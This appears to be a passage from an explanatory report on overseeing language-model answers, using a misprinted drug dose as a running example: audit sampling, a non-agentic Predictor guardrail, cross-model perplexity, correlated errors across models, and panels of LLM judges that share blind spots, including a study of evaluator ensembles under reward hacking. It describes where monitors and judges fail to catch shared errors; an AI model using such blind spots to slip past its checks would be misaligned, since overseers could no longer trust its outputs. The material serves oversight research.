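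The pattern appears only if the auditor sorts the errors by subject, and even then it is only a hint. If the error rate were 10% for every subject, three or more errors in four checks would occur about 0.4% of the time for any one subject. Across 25 subjects, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 9%. The auditor should therefore check more answers on the suspicious subject. In 20 further checks on the misprinted drugs, about 16 answers would be wrong, compared with about two if the error rate were 10%.

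The first sample can also miss the pattern. In roughly one audit in six, an auditor who checks 100 random answers would find at most one wrong answer about the misprinted drugs. Sampling a fixed number of answers from each subject avoids this, provided the subject list separates these drugs from the rest.

Auditing only high-confidence answers is a good way to look for systematic errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 errors, misprints made up 10% of all errors but 69% of those with at least 95% confidence. Auditing these high-confidence answers would find fewer errors per answer checked, but most of the errors found would be misprints.

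Random audits can still miss a rare error for a long time. If one answer in 2,500 gives the wrong dose for a single drug, an auditor needs about 7,500 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such answer. Checking the dose of a dangerous drug directly takes less work than waiting for a random audit to find the error.

Audits also provide labels for training an estimator. If a hospital trains its estimator only on answers that reviewers checked because of low confidence, the training data contains no confident errors. Auditing a random sample of the high-confidence answers can supply examples of these errors.

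### A non-agentic estimator of risk

An estimator could itself become unreliable if its training rewards it for pleasing people or for bringing about some outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a separate system called Scientist AI, which estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. It is meant to be non-agentic, meaning that it doesn't choose its predictions for their effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, is safe.

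The system would first rewrite its training data to record "this handbook gives the dose as 50 mg" as a fact about the handbook, and treat "the dose is 50 mg" as a hypothesis that might explain what the handbook says. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proofs would count as facts about the world. The Predictor would then learn to approximate the probability that a Bayesian reasoner would give each hypothesis after seeing all the data.

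Before releasing an answer, a guardrail would query the Predictor for the probability of harm if the system answers and if it abstains. It would then compare their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the probability of harm is 3% with the answer and 0.1% without it, the log-odds differ by about 3.4. With a limit of 2, the system would withhold the answer.

During training, developers may not reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, according to what happens after its predictions are released. Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes a dangerous Predictor unlikely. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a Predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way over many questions. They give the bound

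P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, among Predictors drawn at random, as they are before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are small but do not derive values for a real system.

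Separating claims from facts could help when a dose is misprinted. A Predictor could account for the possibility that a hundred handbooks copied one source, as the reasoner in an earlier example did, and assign a 10% probability to the dose being wrong. A guardrail might then withhold the dose, but it would also withhold many correct doses that rest on a single source.

The safety argument does not guarantee even this much, because it measures safety against the Bayesian reasoner's probabilities rather than the truth. If the data make that reasoner 97% sure of 50 mg, a Predictor that also gives 97% has fully met its training objective. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their guarantee honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

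Another objection is that most writing consists of claims, so the Predictor would rarely see a plain fact outside science and mathematics. It might then learn to predict what people say about a drug instead of what is true about it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system must always consider "X is true" as one explanation of why someone claimed X. They expect the system to favor such explanations because one fact can account for many claims. They call this an assumption that needs testing, and they specify what rewriting the data must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

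The Predictor might also contain information that is missing from its outputs. Bengio and colleagues want those outputs to include the hypotheses behind its estimates, written in ordinary language, so that people can inspect them and training can penalise explanations that do not support their conclusions. They acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem, because some internal representations may be impossible to put into words.

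*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a guardrail may give unreliable numbers when it estimates harm in a scenario it considers almost impossible, since a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero. The paper proposes rejecting questions whose premises are too improbable. But if the Predictor is nearly certain of the misprinted dose, it could reject a question that begins "suppose the safe dose is 5 mg".

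A hospital that audits two versions of an estimator would normally keep whichever made fewer errors in use, but the Predictor's ban on feedback rules this out. The hospital could add the audited doses to the data for a later Predictor, but it would have to keep checking the current Predictor's answers in the meantime.

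## Other models as a check on confident errors

A second language model costs far less than a pharmacist and may have been trained on different texts. If one model gives a dose of 50 mg with 97% confidence and another gives 5 mg, an overseer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct dose. But if both models learned the misprint, they give the same wrong dose, and the overseer has no reason to look further. The check's usefulness therefore depends on how often models make the same mistakes.

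### Cross-model perplexity

The checking model does not have to answer the question itself. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give it the question together with the other model's answer and record the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. For an answer of m tokens, cross-model perplexity is

1 / (v₁ × v₂ × … × vₘ)^(1/m),

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the checking model's probabilities. This is one divided by token confidence, except that the probabilities come from a different model. If the checking model gives "50" a probability of .02 and "mg" one of .98, the perplexity is about 7.1, which marks the answer as suspicious. If it learned the same misprint and gives .98 and .99, the perplexity is 1.02, close to the minimum of 1.

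In one of Gorbett and Jana's examples, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which exposes the error.

In tests of seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters, cross-model perplexity detected wrong answers on MMLU with an average AUROC of .727. The answering model's own entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible tokens, averaged .595. When Qwen-7B checked answers from OLMo-7B, a model of the same size, cross-model perplexity scored .896, while OLMo's own entropy scored .503, about the same as guessing.

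The table gives the average AUROC of five scores for pairs in which the checking model was more accurate by more than 5 percentage points. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA without | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of the answering model | .611 | .747 | .804 | .728 |
| Checking model's P(True) | .518 | .510 | .526 | .603 |
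| Checking model's entropy | .628 | .759 | .737 | .621 |
| Cross-model perplexity | .749 | .679 | .761 | .623 |
| Whether the checking model gives the same answer | .756 | .782 | .789 | .898 |

Asking the checking model directly whether the answer was true worked worst. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked best on three of the four sets, but takes more computation. The .898 on GSM8K is probably high largely because Qwen-7B solved 90% of the problems, which made its answers almost an answer key for much weaker models.

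The method fails when both models lack the same knowledge. With Qwen-7B checking Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of .42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached .85. A correct answer can also have high perplexity because the checking model would have worded it differently.

A second model can help most when the first keeps giving the same wrong answer, because repeated sampling is then least likely to reveal the error. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared long answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When one model's samples agreed with each other, the other models' answers differed from them in meaning more often if the samples were wrong. Combining disagreement between models with sample agreement improved both the ranking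 of answers and decisions about when to abstain.

### How often models share errors

Models from different companies can learn the same error from the same web pages, as the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" suggests. Ding compared Claude models with GPT-4.1 and mostly found more shared errors than chance would explain.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard called Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

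More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the study's regression gives an agreement rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the rise, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Accurate models may also fail mainly on questions with one tempting wrong option.

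Kim and colleagues also graded some models using other models' answers as the answer key. Each judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. An overseer who estimates a model's error rate this way will tend to underestimate it if the model is less accurate than the judge.

Taking the most common answer from many models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

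The vote still beat the average model, which was right 74.6% of the time, and nobody can identify the best model without an answer key. But if the errors had been independent, a majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time. A few of the hardest questions were unfair, for example because they referred to a document the models had not received, so not all the shared failures reflect shared beliefs.

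Voting across models works better when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from four developers solve each problem independently, then used their agreement to choose among 12 candidate solutions from one of the models. On 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, this method chose the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 candidates. On GPQA, which is multiple-choice, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance.

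Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect. This never happened on the AIME problems, but it happened on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of those in MMLU-Pro, where ten fixed options make wrong answers more likely to coincide. In the simplest version of Liu's model, the rate for M models is

P(all M are wrong) × sᴹ,

where s is the probability that a model that errs falls for the most common misconception. If four models are all wrong on 20% of questions and s is .6, they share a wrong answer on .20 × .6⁴ = 2.6% of them. For a misprint that every model learned, both factors are 1.

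The figures for GPQA may not be typical of these models. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of the questions, but Ding found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a panel member, was right on 80% of the questions where its own samples mostly agreed.

If every model gets a question wrong, the combined answer will also be wrong, whether the system takes a vote or picks one model's answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), though faulty marking may explain some of these failures. The expected share, based on correlations between pairs of models, was only about 2%.

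Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine this rate. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as if their errors were independent. These figures are possible if every question is missed by either none of the models or exactly two, in which case all three are never wrong together. They are also possible if every question is missed by either exactly one model or all three, in which case all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions.

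### The false-agreement formula

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest kind of check, in which two models separately judge whether the same claim is true. False agreement is the share of false claims that both accept. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

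false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent. The second follows from the definition of correlation, which is the excess overlap divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept .10 × .05 = .005, or 0.5%, of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of .3, that rate rises to .005 + .3 × √(.10 × .90 × .05 × .95) ≈ .025, or 2.5%. It cannot exceed 5%, because the two models cannot share more errors than the better one makes.

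| Overlap of the errors | False claims that both models accept | Better model's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 90% |
| Correlation of .3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| Complete (correlation of .69) | 5.0% | 0% |

The number of errors that two models with these error rates share can thus vary tenfold, and their accuracy alone does not determine it.

A moderate correlation can also hide a group of errors that the models share completely. Suppose two models answer the hospital's 10,000 questions. On the 9,600 about ordinary drugs, each is wrong 7% of the time, independently of the other. On the misprinted drugs, both give the same 328 wrong answers. They are then both wrong on

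9,600 × .07² + 328 = 375

questions, and the correlation is (.0375 − .01)/.09 = .31. Comparing their answers exposes at least 625 of each model's 1,000 errors, but none of the misprints.

### Contradictory claims

An overseer needs labelled claims to measure p₁, p₂ and ρ, but can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The proportion of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, a lower bound on false agreement.

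Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in six of those both also accept the true one. False agreement is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so it does not contradict itself. If both models do this, the overseer sees two consistent models in agreement, just as if they were right.

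Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better lower bound exists without labels or further assumptions. The reason is the two-worlds argument, applied to a pair of models: if both accept only the claim that 61 is larger, their verdicts would be the same whether that claim was true or false. Similarly, two models that learned the misprint would both accept "the safe dose is 50 mg" and reject its opposite, so they would add nothing to the lower bound.

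The researchers tested the method on 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The floor initially covered 71% to 98% of the false agreement between the models' answers, depending on the dataset, partly because the models tended to say yes to everything. After correction for that tendency, it covered 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was still false after the correction, and the floor covered only 2 to 11 percentage points of that.

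The floor is least informative for models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones an overseer would most like to use. Their floor is near zero no matter how many false claims they accept.

### Different families and a detector for shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues also applied the formula to probes that predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a classifier to the same activations. Averaged over all pairs and datasets, false agreement was 9.1% for mass-mean probes and 13.3% for the models' answers when both methods accepted the same share of claims. The improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

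They then compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families.

| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | .36 | .26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | .42 | .35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reliably lowered the correlation but had little effect on false agreement, because the correlation term accounts for only about half of it. Some of the models available only for mixed pairs were also less accurate than average. Without those models, mixing families lowered false agreement by about one point with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic ones. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an overseer would gain far more by measuring shared errors for particular pairs than by choosing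 models from different developers.

Finally, they trained a detector to find the false claims among those both probes had accepted. With mass-mean probes, its AUROC was .82 on datasets it had trained on but only about .64 on new ones, and it ranked claims worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests on new data. Using both models' activations worked no better than using those of the better model alone. A logistic probe trained only to recognise true claims outperformed the detector on familiar data, with an AUROC of .90. Many shared errors can therefore be detected from either model's activations alone, so a better probe on one model may be more useful than a second model.

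### Panels of judges

Developers often use several language models as judges and trust a verdict more when the judges agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges such a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of models was .391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × .391) = 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

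All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel was right on 72.0% of all items, almost the same as its best member, and on two similar datasets the best member was more accurate than the panel. Keeping only one judge per family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9.

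Some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion, since people disagreed to a moderate or high degree on two thirds of the items. However, the panel was also only about as useful as two judges when choosing the better of two responses, a task with more definite answers. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025.

Disagreement within the panel was still a useful signal. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. An overseer who checked only those 681 items would have found about 251 of the 280 errors, whereas checking the same number at random would have found about 191. The judges were unanimous on the other 29 errors.

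Models can be especially likely to share confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by an automatic judge that was not a language model. Three language-model judges each repeated 80 or 81 of them. However, many of the labels used to identify these errors were disputable. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of the errors, and they were unanimous on only 10.

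Adding similar judges can even make the problem harder to notice. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates a judge's lasting bias from noise that varies between judgments. If the biases of twelve judges have a correlation of .9, averaging reduces bias only as much as using 12/(1 + 11 × .9) = 1.1 independent judges. If the noise is independent, averaging cuts its standard deviation to 1/√12, or 29%, of one judge's. The panel's scores become much steadier but stay almost as biased. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that when errors are positively correlated, some error remains no matter how large the committee is.

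### Errors common to every judge

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Leaving out constant differences between judges, the score that judge j gives an answer is

rⱼ = q + eⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. Now raise q by any amount h and lower every eⱼ by h. All the scores stay the same, and so does anything an overseer could calculate from them. If three judges give an answer 8, 8 and 9 out of 10, its quality could be about 8, or it could be 3 with all the judges about 5 points too generous.

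To see why disagreement does not help, let each error be c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J judges and the uⱼ are independent with equal variance. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

With four judges and Var(u) = 1, disagreement is .75 regardless of the common error, c. The variance of the average score's error is .25 with no common error and 4.25 when Var(c) = 4.

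The error that the judges share matters more when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because the system may pick an answer that all the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on the resulting loss in quality grows with the square root of ln K, where K is the number of answers. Raising K from 4 to 64 multiplies the bound by about 1.7.

Cases with known answers solve this problem because they fix q. If the hospital knows that a drug's dose is 5 mg and four judges all approve 50 mg, it has observed a shared error directly. An imperfect source of truth is less useful. If the hospital estimates quality with random error of variance τ² and subtracts this estimate from each judge's score, the same random error enters every difference. That error looks like one common to all the judges and raises the apparent Var(c) by τ².

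Afrin and Shihab show that two sources can remove this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The hospital calculates the differences from each source separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets. The sources' errors average out in the covariance. A laboratory measurement and a pharmacist's judgment might qualify, but two handbooks with the same misprint would not.

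Their strictest use of this method sets a guaranteed limit on the loss from picking the highest-scoring answer. With 80 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, that limit was uninformative because it was no lower than the largest possible loss. They estimate that useful precision would take about 100,000 pairs. Estimating how often judges share an error takes far less data. With 100 wrong answers of a given kind, the standard error of the share that all judges approve is at most 5 percentage points.

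*JuryProbe* (2026) gives judges deliberately corrupted factual claims and measures how often they miss the same ones. When the panel accepts a new claim and the estimated risk of a shared error is high, the system checks the claim against source documents. The test cases have to resemble the errors the panel needs to catch, though. Judges that notice invented falsehoods could still approve a misprint they learned in training, so the hospital's test would need some doses that the judges' training texts got wrong.

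### How much diversity helps

Choosing models that produce text in different ways reduces shared errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the differences between 38 models with a file-compression program. If C(x) is the compressed length of a response x and C(xy) is that of two responses joined together, their distance is

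(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Responses that share phrasing and structure compress well together, so the distance between them is small. The researchers adjusted for the distance between shuffled versions of the same responses, so that length and the mix of characters would not affect the result.

They calculated these distances from replies to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models whose replies differed more shared fewer wrong answers on every benchmark. The correlation was modest, averaging −.22 after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how much their replies differed in meaning.

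Tieman and Markou then selected the 200 most diverse groups of five models and compared them with other groups whose members were about equally accurate. Each group answered if at least three members agreed and otherwise abstained.

| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

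Diversity thus removed about one wrong answer in ten, without lowering accuracy or requiring any labelled questions from the benchmarks. When the rule required four of the five to agree, the diverse groups mainly abstained more often, and the answers they gave were no more likely to be right.

The gain may be small because current models differ so little. By Kohli's formula, lowering the correlation between nine judges from .39 to .20 would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges instead of 2.2. Tieman and Markou suggest that models have become more alike because of similar training data and methods, and perhaps because they are trained on one another's outputs. Someone who wants a second opinion on the 50 mg dose should therefore find out which sources the other model was trained on or can search, since even a model from another company may rely on the same handbooks.
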